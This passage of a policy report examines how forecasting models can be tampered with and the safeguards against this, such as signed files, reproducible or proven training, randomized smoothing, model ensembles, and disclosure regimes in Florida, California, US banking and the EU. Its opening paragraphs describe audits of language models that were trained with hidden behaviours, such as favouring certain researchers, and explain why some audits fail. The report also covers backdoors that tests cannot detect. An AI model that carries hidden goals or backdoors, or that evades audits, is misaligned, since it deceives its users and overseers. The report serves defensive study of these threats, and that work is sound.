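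White-box tools helped less overall but made a large difference in some cases. For one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 attempts with conversation alone and in 14 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, but having the model write the user's side of the conversation did. It invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and with this clue the investigator's successes rose to 14 or 15 out of 16 attempts.

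The most successful tools need only black-box access, but the auditor must control exactly how text enters the model, which a customer of an online service may be unable to do. Success also depended on how the models were trained, averaging 51% across the tools for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest. A real audit would probably be harder, because the investigator in these tests knew that every model had a hidden behavior.

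An auditor could compare a forecaster's numbers as well as its conversations. Suppose a supplier has trained a model to favour one company by five percentage points. The auditor could write 36 short sets of invented evidence, run each once with that company's name and once with a competitor's, and compare the forecasts. In Lu and Zhang's tests, two runs of the same small model on the same question differed by six points on average. With that much noise, chance would typically shift the average of 36 comparisons by only about 1.25 points, so the five-point bias would be easy to see within a day. However, there might be legitimate reasons for the two companies' forecasts to differ, and the auditor would first have to suspect the right company.

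## Which safeguards limit tampering and its damage?

The best-supported safeguards are simple, such as guarding instruments and controlling who can change a model. They address the kinds of tampering documented in Colorado and at Two Sigma, while more advanced safeguards target backdoors and adversarial inputs, which researchers have shown only in the laboratory. Every safeguard has gaps, so an institution needs protection at several stages.

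### Instruments and records

An agency can fence off its instruments to make tampering harder, and compare each instrument with its neighbours to make false readings easier to notice. Suppose three gauges on one stretch of river usually agree to within 5 centimetres. If one suddenly reads 60 centimetres lower than the others, software can set its readings aside until someone inspects it. Comparing readings catches crude tampering, like the suspected heating of the Paris sensor, but misses small changes spread over many instruments, like the noise in the GenCast experiments. It also misses tampering by a company that supplies all the data. The main cost is the extra instruments. Someone also has to check rejected readings quickly, because a blocked channel or a flash flood can cause a real difference at one gauge.

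A digital signature lets an agency detect changes made to a data file after the supplier signed it. Software reduces the file to a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single digit. The supplier signs the hash, and the agency recomputes it and checks the signature. The SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) describes extending a signing system for models to datasets. Signing takes little computing, though somebody has to manage the secret keys. A signature can't show that a reading was true. If someone warms a thermometer to 22°C before the measurement, the false reading will be signed and will pass the check.

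### Control over changes

Two Sigma's ticket system for parameter changes failed because nobody reviewed the tickets. A better control covers everything that can alter a forecast, including correction factors and ensemble weights. One employee proposes a change, a second tests and approves it, and the system records both names in a log that neither can edit. Operators can also hash the running model every day and compare the result with the approved version's hash to detect changes that bypassed review.

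Requiring a second person to approve model changes stops an employee acting alone, but not two who cooperate. It also misses a backdoor that was already in the model when the reviewer approved it. The reviewer should not gain from the result, because they may then share the modeller's interests. JPMorgan's own reviewers, for example, approved the model that halved its investment office's reported risk. Review also takes staff time and delays corrections. An agency may need to fix a fault during a storm without waiting for approval, but an insider could use the same emergency route, so someone should review every such change the next day.

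### Signed model files

Signatures can protect a trained model too. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, says the team that trains a model is generally not the team that uses it, so the file has to pass between them. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced an OpenSSF tool that signs models of any type and size. If someone swaps the file on its way to the user, the signature check fails. *Position*, a 2025 paper on open models in general, reports that attackers have already exploited some weaknesses in their supply chain.

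A signature identifies a model's supplier but doesn't show that the supplier is honest. A dishonest contractor can sign a backdoored model, although the signature would later help to prove where the model came from. Google (2023) acknowledges that signing can't resolve every question users have about a model.

A town that receives a forecast might also want to know that it came from the approved model. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes a chain of signatures from the training data to each output. The draft is not a standard, and Sharif reports that no production system yet signs individual outputs in this way.

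### Repeating the training

A buyer who doubts a supplier could repeat the training and check whether it produces the same model. A mismatch wouldn't prove tampering, because the models usually differ even when the supplier is honest. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that results can differ even on the same hardware.

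In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made the training of a language model with 1.6 billion parameters reproducible by fixing the order of every operation. They published the training data, and anyone can rerun a single training step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the published result. Repeating the whole run on one machine is impractical, so they want many auditors to share the steps.

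Auditors would have to rerun nearly every training step to reliably catch a supplier who tampered with just one. If they rerun a random 1% of steps, they have a 92% chance of catching a supplier who cheated on 250 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one who overwrote the model in a single step.

Training this way took about five times as long as with standard software on 48 processors, and nearly seven times as long on eight. At that rate, a river model that normally trains in an hour might take five to seven hours, a delay an agency could easily accept. The method exposes a supplier who secretly adds poisoned records. But if the published data already contain them, repeating the training will reproduce the backdoor.

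Any check on training also has to cover the random numbers used in it, because in 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues described white-box backdoors that an attacker can plant by tampering with those numbers alone. They suggest that the buyer could supply the numbers, or that several parties could generate them together, which is safe if at least one party is honest.

### Proving the training

Repeating the training requires access to the data, which a supplier may want to keep private. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets the supplier show it followed a stated procedure without revealing the data or the model. The buyer can check a proof in seconds or less, but producing one is slow. The table gives recent figures from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

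| What the supplier proves | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One step of full training | About 10 million | About 15 minutes |
| One step of training a small add-on | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes |
| One run of the finished model | 13 billion | About 13 minutes |
| A score on an auditor's test (main operations only) | 13 billion | About 2 minutes |

At 15 minutes a step, proving 100,000 steps of full training would take nearly three years, even for the small network in the first row. Liang and colleagues consider such proofs impractical for large language models with current techniques. Proving the training of only an add-on is more manageable, although each proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step itself. Proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds a step, or two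 to four days for 10,000 steps, but according to Xia and colleagues it does not report the model's size.

Proving that the approved model produced a single output is much more practical. An agency that publishes one river forecast a day could spend 13 minutes on each proof. These figures come from language and image models, so the time for a weather model could be quite different.

The test-score proof in the last row stops a supplier from tuning its model to the test, because the supplier must commit to the model before the auditor chooses the test cases. However, the proof covers only the score, so a backdoored model will pass if the test doesn't include the trigger. Proofs of training, like repeated training, don't rule out poisoned data, since a supplier can truthfully prove that it trained on such data.

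Secure chips that vouch for the program they have run are a faster alternative, but the buyer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Adding noise to the input

Randomized smoothing protects a finished model from small changes to its live input. Operators add random noise to the input, run the model, repeat this many times and average the forecasts:

g(x) = average of f(x + e)

Here f is the original model, x is the input and e is noise with standard deviation σ in each reading. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) notes that smoothing doesn't require retraining. However, the model must run perhaps 100 times for each forecast.

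Averaging limits how far an attacker can move the result. Suppose all forecasts lie in a range of width M, and the attacker changes the input by a total of d, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The smoothed forecast then moves by at most:

M × (2Φ(d ÷ 2σ) − 1)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a river flow between 0 and 1,000 cubic metres a second, the limit is 40 if d is a tenth of σ, but 383 if d equals σ.

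The guarantee is weak for models with many inputs. If an attacker changes a million values by a thousandth of σ each, the total (Euclidean) change is σ, so the guarantee would offer little protection against the kind of noise used on GenCast. Increasing σ lowers the limit on how far the forecast can move, but it blurs details that the forecast may depend on.

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested smoothing on a neural forecasting model, using data that included exchange rates, traffic and electricity use. Smoothing usually reduced the damage from moderate and strong attacks, but it could make forecasts slightly worse when the attack was weak. Training the model on noisy data helped more consistently and also tended to improve ordinary accuracy, but it carries no guarantee without smoothing.

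Smoothing, which averages a model's forecasts over noisy copies of an input, is a poor defence against backdoors. It ensures that similar inputs get similar forecasts, but those forecasts can all be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large a change the trigger makes. But a supplier who expects the noise can design a larger trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adds that a supplier can corrupt the forecasts for every input close to a chosen case, so that averaging them gives the same wrong answer.

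### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper proves that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that no test can detect. The defender runs the model on random ordinary inputs and uses those outputs to work out the answer for a suspicious input, without relying on the model's own answer to it.

Suppose a river's flow is 100 plus ten times the rainfall in millimetres. A backdoored model follows this rule for almost every input, but for 40 millimetres it gives 300 instead of 500. To recover the correct value, the agency queries the model at two random inputs, such as 10 and 20 millimetres, and gets 200 and 300. A straight line through those two points gives 500 at 40 millimetres. One of the random inputs might also be corrupted, so the agency repeats the process with other pairs and takes the median. The agency needs only black-box access to the model.

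The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The model must be accurate on most inputs, which the agency can test on fresh records. The true relationship between inputs and outcomes must be close to a simple form, such as a straight line or a polynomial. For yes-or-no inputs, the form can be something like a small decision tree. The agency must also know how the inputs are distributed, and the main proofs assume that every input in a region is equally likely.

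The basic method for linear relationships also magnifies errors. The model's error in most cases must be smaller than the error the agency will tolerate by a factor of 20 times the number of input variables. With 100 variables, an agency that will tolerate an error of 100 cubic metres a second needs a model that is usually accurate to within 0.05 cubic metres a second. A second version magnifies errors less and prevents systematic bias, provided that the noise in the real outcomes is random and no attacker controls it.

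Few real forecasts meet these conditions. Once soil is saturated, rain makes the river rise much faster, so a repair that fits a straight line to ordinary days would underestimate a flood and could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

Later work has also moved away from detection. *ServeGuard* (2026) instead tries to confine hidden behaviour, measured against a publicly declared monitor. Nobody appears to have used either approach on a working forecasting system.

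### Combining models

Suppose five models forecast a river flow of 100, 104, 98, 102 and 20, and someone has tampered with the last one. The mean is 84.8, but the median is 100. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* that one false value can move a mean by any amount, while a median withstands tampering as long as fewer than half the values are false.

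The attacker still has a little influence. With the other four forecasts unchanged, a false fifth one can put the median anywhere from 100 to 102. If the town issues a warning at 101, the false forecast can trigger or prevent it.

The median fails if all five models learned from the same poisoned data. Suppose the fifth model is now honest and forecasts 101, so the median is also 101. If someone had lowered the flood records in a shared archive by 20% and every model had learned that reduction, the forecasts would be 80, 83.2, 78.4, 81.6 and 80.8. The median and the mean would both be 80.8, and the close agreement between the forecasts would make the result look trustworthy.

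An institution that trains its own models can filter suspicious records during training, as TimeGuard does, or train several models on separate data, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do. They split the training data into parts, train one small model on each and take the median of the forecasts. Suppose 90 of 101 models forecast a flow above the warning level. The median stays above it as long as 51 of them do, so an attacker must corrupt at least 40 of the 90 to change that. Each poisoned record reaches only one model, so the attacker needs at least 40 records in 40 different parts. In their tests, they could guarantee up to 50% of predictions against an attacker who had altered 1% of the training data, and up to 30% against one who had altered 4%.

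River records are harder to separate because one reading appears in several overlapping windows. The records would have to be split into long blocks of time or by source, and someone who tampered with one gauge for years could still corrupt every time block.

Splitting the data also gives each model less to learn from. In a test on network data, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found that accuracy fell to just over 20% with 100 parts, although a special training method generally raised it back to 70–80%. More parts don't always give more protection. On a standard set of handwritten digits, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) could guarantee resistance to 356 false labels with 12 parts but only 82 with 1,200 parts.

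Splitting the training data among a modest number of models may be enough to defend against a realistic attack. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) combined 20 language models by majority vote, which in one case cut an attack's success rate from 35.7% to 1.5%.

### Acting on a forecast and withdrawing it

An institution can limit the damage from a false forecast by not acting automatically on a single source, but the effect depends on how it combines sources. Suppose two models make independent errors, and each misses 10% of floods and gives a false alarm on 2% of ordinary days. If the institution acts only when both models predict a flood, it will miss 19% of floods and act on a false alarm on 0.04% of ordinary days. If it acts when either model predicts one, it will miss only 1% of floods, but false alarms will rise to about 4% of ordinary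 days.

| Rule | Floods missed | False alarms | Floods missed if someone silences one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn if either model predicts a flood | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Warn only if both do | 19% | 0.04% | 100% |

Requiring two models to agree before issuing a flood warning helps prevent false alarms, but it lets an attacker block every warning by suppressing one model's flood forecasts. When a missed flood would be worse than a false alarm, the agency should treat a flood forecast from either model as grounds for a warning and have a person examine any disagreement.

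Making automatic payments rise gradually with the forecast can reduce the temptation to manipulate it. In the earlier relief-fund example, lowering the forecast from 0.31 to 0.29 withheld the full €5 million. If the payment instead rose steadily from zero at 0.20 to €5 million at 0.40, the same change would withhold only €500,000. But the fund would then sometimes pay when the risk is fairly low.

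A second model, such as a physics model run alongside an AI one, is also useful as a fallback. It should come from a different supplier and use different data where possible. Staff should run it every day, because a backup unused for a year may no longer accept current data. This takes computing and staff time, and the fallback may be less accurate.

The agency should decide in advance who can withdraw a forecast and how to reach everyone who received it. It should publish the fallback forecast in place of the withdrawn one, since users might take a blank page to mean there is no danger. Someone could also withdraw a forecast to suppress a genuine warning, so cancelling a warning should require a second person's approval.

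To roll back a model, the agency needs a signed copy from before the tampering. The changes at Two Sigma took place over 21 months, so recent backups might all have been compromised. Staff should save the suspicious inputs before they restore anything. Kaneko notes that defenders often get the examples they need to reconstruct a trigger rule from analysis after an incident. Knowing the rule would let staff block new triggers as well as the ones already seen.

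| Stage | Measure | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Guarded instruments, comparison with neighbours | Crude tampering with one instrument | Small changes across many instruments |
| Training data | Signed records | Later changes to the archive | False readings |
| Training data | Separate data for each model | A limited number of poisoned records | Poison in every part |
| Model | Locked parameters, logs, second reviewer | Secret changes by one employee | Collusion, backdoors already present |
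| Model | Signed files | A swapped model | A dishonest supplier |
| Model | Repeated or proven training | Undeclared data or steps | Poison in the declared data |
| Live use | Noise added to inputs | Small adversarial changes | Large triggers, small changes to very many inputs |
| Live use | Removal without detection | Backdoors, if the true relationship is simple | Most complex forecasts |
| Output | Median of several models | Tampering with fewer than half | Shared poisoned data |
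| Decision | Second source, fallback model, withdrawal plan | Continued reliance on a bad forecast | Harm before anyone notices |

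## What should be disclosed, and to whom?

People who act on a forecast need to know its purpose, its uncertainty and any known bias. Independent reviewers need to see the code, data and parameters behind it, and regulators need reports of incidents and model changes. The maker of a flawed system should usually hear about the flaw before the public does. No single set of rules appears to require all of this for every kind of high-stakes forecast.

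| Who is told | What they need | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Purpose, uncertainty, known bias, version changes | Adjusting their decisions |
| Independent reviewers | Code, data and parameters, with the means to run them | Checking that the users were told the truth |
| Regulators | Incidents and model changes | Seeing a fault that recurs across institutions |
| The system's maker | Evidence of the flaw, before publication | Repairing it before others exploit it |

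Telling users about a known bias takes little effort, as with the flood agency's printed 5% margin. Telling them about version changes is just as important. Suppose a town issues a warning when the forecast river flow reaches 950 cubic metres a second, and a new model's forecasts are 8% lower than the old one's. A flow that the old model forecast at 1,000 is now forecast at 920, so the town issues no warning unless it has been told to lower its threshold. In 2012, JPMorgan failed to tell investors about its new value-at-risk (VaR) model, although US securities rules already required companies to explain material changes of this kind.

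Reviewers need the code and the parameters together, because the locked code alone would not have revealed the changes at Two Sigma.

Software security researchers commonly give a maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. Obermeyer and colleagues took a similar approach when they worked with the manufacturer of the biased health score. Researchers who follow this practice assume that the maker did not introduce the flaw deliberately. If the evidence suggests that a supplier planted the bias, an early warning gives it time to delete records, so the researcher should go to a regulator or the affected institution first. Users may also need a warning before the repair period ends, for example if the flood season is about to start.

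### Florida's review of hurricane models

Florida has the most thorough of these regimes. Since the 1990s, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has reviewed the catastrophe models that insurers use to justify home insurance prices. Its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out the current rules, which forbid bias in either direction. A modelling company publishes a long submission, then shows its trade secrets to a team of outside experts at its own offices. The experts can trace a feature of their choice from the written requirement through the code to the tests. The commission can discuss trade secrets in closed meetings but must vote in public.

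Several of the rules would make covert bias harder:

- Any change that alters an expected loss in Florida needs a new version number.
- The company must show how much each change to the model alters expected losses, county by county.
- Insurers may not adjust an accepted model, and the software must offer them only the accepted settings for a Florida rate filing.
- The company must report any later discovery that the model differs from the one the commission accepted.

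If the problem discovered changes an expected loss in any ZIP code by more than 1%, the commission suspends the model immediately, and the company normally has 60 days to correct it. For a house with an expected hurricane loss of $800 a year, the threshold is $8.

There is evidence that the commission uses these powers. In 2007, Risk Management Solutions withdrew a model that forecast hurricane losses over five years after reviewers concluded that it did not meet some standards (Claims Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007)). In October 2010, the commission suspended an AIR Worldwide model over a software error (Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Suspends Previously Approved AIR's Hurricane* (2010)). In 2013, it invalidated another Risk Management Solutions model because a minor error had affected expected losses, and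 it accepted a corrected version (Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Approves Corrected RMS Model* (2013)).

The most informative case came in December 2021. Letters from the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2022) show that Applied Research Associates reported an error in a model that the commission had accepted six months earlier. The commission suspended the model six days after the date of the company's letter. In 2010, 2013 and 2021, the errors became known only after the experts had approved the models, so the duty to report mattered as well as the review. Nothing suggests that any of these errors was deliberate, and a company that had planted a bias would be much less likely to report it.

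The experts might also miss a hidden instruction, because they trace features that the company has described, and a backdoor would not be among them. But Florida also pays for a public hurricane model, which its insurance regulator can use when it examines a proposed price. The Florida Statutes require the public model to pass the same review as the private ones. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) records that experts inspected the latest version over three days in May 2025. Six organisations, including the public model's, had models accepted under the 2023 standards, so comparing the models should reveal an unusually low figure for one ZIP code, unless they share the error.

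In November 2025, five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer systems, although the team that inspects the models had specialists in all three. A new standard requires companies to document how they use AI, including how they collected data and trained the models, but the first reviews under it aren't due until 2027. The commission reviews hurricane and flood models for residential insurance, but not wildfire or earthquake models or the forecasts that weather services issue before a storm.

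### California's newer review

California adopted rules in December 2024 that let insurers use catastrophe models to project wildfire losses when they apply to change their prices. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Pre-Application Required Information Determination ("PRID") Procedure*, a state review determines what information about a model an insurer must supply with its application. The review does not certify that the model is right, and the California Department of Insurance (2025) describes it as voluntary. It can cover many kinds of insurance model, but the department is starting with wildfire.

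The department completed its first review, of a Verisk model, in July 2025 (California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025)). It completed a second, of a Karen Clark & Company model, about a week later, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Consumer Watchdog (2024), a campaign group, objected that the draft rules set no uniform standards, required no approval of models, guaranteed no minimum of public information and exempted models already in use for up to four years. The state has since partly answered these objections. The California Department of Insurance's *Wildfire Catastrophe Model Checklist* (2025) lists the disclosures and test cases that a review should consider, and the notice of the Verisk decision went to Consumer Watchdog as well as to the company. The objection about approval still stands,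 since people can easily mistake a completed review for an endorsement. There is no sign yet that California has suspended a model or made a company withdraw one, but the system is too new for that to mean much.

### Model rules for US banks

For 15 years, the main US guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. In it, regulators asked banks to document their models, validate them and subject them to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough authority to force a change. The guidance set no minimum bank size (Management Solutions, 2026).

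The guidance did not prevent two of the best-known failures of this kind, although it was in force during both. In 2012, JPMorgan's new model halved the risk reported for its investment office, and in 2022, Silicon Valley Bank adopted a convenient assumption about its deposits. Nobody can count the failures the guidance did prevent, and supervisors criticised Silicon Valley Bank's modelling four months before the bank collapsed.

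On 17 April 2026, the bank regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The full text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, validation and documentation, and tells banks to validate models they buy, even when the vendor withholds the code. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor control of models breaks a law or makes a bank unsafe.

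The regulators allow flexibility because banks and models differ too much for one set of practices to suit them all. This is sensible for a small bank with a few simple models, but less convincing for self-serving bias. The new text says the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on where the validators sit in the organisation. Yet even a rigorous validator has a reason to ignore such bias if they report to the trading desk.

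The guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. That probably wouldn't exempt JPMorgan's spreadsheet with the faulty formula, which was part of a statistical model, but a bank could argue otherwise. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of them. In November the OCC issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess such systems. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that the framework creates no new requirements but makes it more valuable to keep enough records to reconstruct what an AI did.

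All this guidance concerns banks, so neither the old version nor the new one applied to the forecasting models of Two Sigma, an investment firm. The guidance also gives the public no right to see anything.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act is the only one of these regimes that mentions data poisoning. Developers of "high-risk" systems must state their systems' accuracy and, where appropriate, protect them against poisoned training data, tampered components and adversarial inputs. The systems must keep automatic logs, and developers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

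These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Evidence of their effect will not be available until they apply.

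The list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, pricing life and health insurance, and sorting emergency patients by urgency. It also includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not include weather forecasts, epidemic forecasts, catastrophe models for home insurance, or a bank's value-at-risk model. A flood forecast might count if it were used as a safety component of a waterworks, but it would not count if it were sent to a mayor.

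The minimum period for keeping logs is generally six months. The changes at Two Sigma went on for 21 months, so an investigator arriving at the end could have found the earliest logs already deleted.

Separate duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. They include publishing a summary of the training material and, for the most powerful models, testing against attacks and reporting serious incidents. A company that only feeds news articles to such a model and sells the resulting forecasts would not normally have these duties.

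### Reporting epidemic forecasts

The EPIFORGE guidelines, which Pollett and colleagues published in 2021, are a 19-item checklist for research papers on epidemic forecasting. Under them, researchers should state the purpose of a forecast, the source of the data, the model's assumptions and how uncertain the results are. They should share their data and code or explain why they can't. They should also say whether they made the forecast in real time or after the event, so that readers don't mistake a model fitted to a past outbreak for one that predicted it.

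The checklist is voluntary, and no one has to verify the answers. It is written for research papers, so a health ministry that puts a forecast on its website can ignore it. A 2022 review of 136 papers on COVID-19 models in the United States showed the need for such a checklist. It found that 36% of the papers did not state the model's limitations and half did not express uncertainty. No study appears to have measured whether the guidelines have improved papers.

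| Regime | Covers | Leaves out | If someone breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida commission | Hurricane and flood models for home insurance | Wildfires, earthquakes, weather forecasts | Suspension or loss of acceptance |
| California review | Insurance models, wildfire first | Models that nobody submits | Voluntary, though the state can reject a price change |
| US bank guidance (2026) | Conventional models, mainly at large banks | Generative AI, investment firms | Nothing for non-compliance alone |
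| EU AI Act | Credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency triage, some infrastructure | Weather, epidemics, home insurance, VaR | Fines, once the duties apply |
| EPIFORGE | Research papers on epidemic forecasts | Forecasts published without a paper | Nothing, unless a journal insists |

### Hurricane Dorian and the Alabama forecast

Scientific-integrity rules are meant to stop officials from misrepresenting a forecast after scientists have made it. A dispute over Hurricane Dorian tested these rules at NOAA, the US weather agency. On 1 September 2019, President Trump wrote on Twitter that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit harder than anticipated. About 20 minutes later, the National Weather Service office in Birmingham correctly told the public that Alabama would see no impact from the storm. Five days later, NOAA issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham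 office for speaking in absolute terms.

The statement did not change any forecast, and anyone could compare it with the archived forecasts, which had given a small part of Alabama a low chance of tropical-storm winds. But it was misleading and hid who was behind it. It might have made an office hesitate to issue a correct but unwelcome forecast in the future.

A panel from the National Academy of Public Administration reported in June 2020 that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its former communications director, Julie Kay Roberts, had violated the agency's scientific-integrity policy by not involving the Birmingham forecasters in drafting a statement about their own work. The inspector general of the Commerce Department, which oversees NOAA, separately found that department officials had driven the process. NOAA's policy did not bind those officials.

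The inquiry led to recommendations on training and on how the two bodies should handle such statements, but to no reported punishment. Jacobs stayed in his post until the administration ended, and in October 2025 the Senate confirmed him as the permanent head of the agency. The rules were somewhat useful because they established publicly what had happened, but they look weak as a deterrent because the finding took nine months, carried no penalty and could not extend to the people who had applied the pressure.

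### Openness and secrecy

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets outsiders test it without the owner's permission. If the agency also publishes each day's input data and random settings, anyone can rerun the forecast and check it against the official figure. Like the rerun of Imperial College's epidemic model, this check would expose changes made to the figure after the model produced it, but not a bias in the model itself.

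The same weights help attackers, as the GenCast experiments showed, and nobody can recall them after people download them. But secrecy offers less protection than it seems to, because employees and suppliers already have copies, and the attack on traffic forecasts needed only a public road map.

Whether to publish a model probably depends on who can alter its inputs. An outsider who has the weights of a global weather model still has to get false data past a weather service. Loan applicants fill in their own forms, and one who had the bank's model could try thousands of small changes until one produced an approval. The case for publishing is therefore much stronger for the weather model. For the loan model, a bank could give independent reviewers full access and publish only the test results.

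Companies also object that openness would hand their work to competitors. Florida has found a good way to address this concern. Modelling companies there refused to reveal trade secrets in public meetings but were willing to reveal all of them if the information stayed confidential and under their control. State law now exempts these secrets from public-records and open-meeting rules, and anyone who steals one can face a felony charge. Companies must still answer the public disclosure questions properly, rather than promise to show the experts the answers later.

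When review is confidential, the public can't check the reviewers. If they miss something or become too friendly with the companies, outsiders may never know. Publishing the reviewers' names, interests and conclusions helps, as does a second model that is open to inspection.

Security is a better reason to delay disclosure than to withhold it permanently. An agency that finds a vulnerability in its data feed should fix it before describing it. It can also withhold details, such as access codes, that would help someone reach an instrument. But it should tell users immediately that a forecast is unreliable, since they can act on that warning without knowing how the attack worked.

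### Keeping old forecasts

An archive makes all the other disclosures easier to check. It should hold each forecast as the institution issued it, with the time, the model version and the input data. It should also include the raw model output, so that later edits are visible, and both the first published and the revised outcomes. Somebody other than the forecaster should keep a copy.

The disclosed record should also include forecasts that the institution never used. Suppose a consultant runs 20 worthless models, each of which makes ten yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin. There is a 68% chance that at least one model gets eight or more right. A client will think that model has skill unless they also see the records of the other 19.

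Records should also continue across model versions. A bank whose 99% VaR covers only 98% of days could easily stay in the regulators' green zone for one year, but it has only about a 4% chance of doing so four years running. If the bank replaces its model every year and the auditor starts a new record each time, that multi-year evidence is lost. When a change does make old errors irrelevant, the bank can show this by running the new version on the old data and publishing both sets of results.

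### Protecting staff who report problems

Evidence of intent is often in internal records, so disclosure rules depend on employees being able to report it. US law protects federal employees who report the censorship of research or technical information, if they reasonably believe that it breaks the law, endangers the public or amounts to gross mismanagement. The SEC, the US securities regulator, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when their information leads to large penalties. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, although they will have little to report under the duties for high-risk systems before December 2027.

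These protections don't always work. The SEC found in its 2025 order against Two Sigma that the firm had required departing employees to declare that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. This violated a whistleblower rule and may have discouraged the people best placed to explain what had happened to the models. Craig McLean, NOAA's acting chief scientist, had publicly promised to look into the Dorian statement. The New York Times reported in October 2020 that he lost that role after asking new political appointees to acknowledge the scientific-integrity policy.

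The law also tends to protect reports of illegal acts or serious danger. An employee who notices that a river model's forecasts are 4% too low and that nobody has told the users may not know whether this qualifies. Institutions can cover such cases by naming someone outside the modelling team to receive reports and promising in writing not to punish reports made in good faith. Confidentiality agreements need not prevent reporting. Since 2016, US law has given people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.
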